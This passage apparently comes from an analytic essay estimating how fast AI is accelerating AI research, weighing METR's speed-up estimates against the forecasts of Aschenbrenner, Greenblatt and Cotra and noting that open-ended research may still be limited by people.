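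Further automation would still have to provide most of the increase in labour needed for a tenfold software pace. If labour has already risen 12-fold, it would have to rise by another 15 to 43 times, based on the middle row of the earlier table. Under the strict ceiling on partial automation, people would then spend at most about half a per cent as many hours on each piece of research as they did before AI. In August, AI systems led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Anthropic was also hiring and buying chips during the speed-up. Greenblatt trusts his formula only up to a roughly 30-fold increase, and this extrapolation goes far beyond that.

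The evidence on timing is more favourable to Aschenbrenner. His slower schedule had a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 and 3 times or more in 2027/28. Software progress at 2.5 to 3 times its old pace in October 2026 would be ahead of that schedule, and the 1.6 to 1.8 times implied by METR's 1.4 ratio for all developers would match it. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's estimate puts progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

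Cotra thinks that the acceleration could compound as better AI speeds up the researchers who build the next model, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, and METR looked at a company that can keep buying chips.

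All of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's tests of public models also found fast gains in abilities that matter for AI research, but those abilities are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task, which suggests that open-ended work lags behind. If the final stage of automation depends on choosing what to study, a company's benchmark scores could keep rising at twice the old rate while its people still limited the pace of research.
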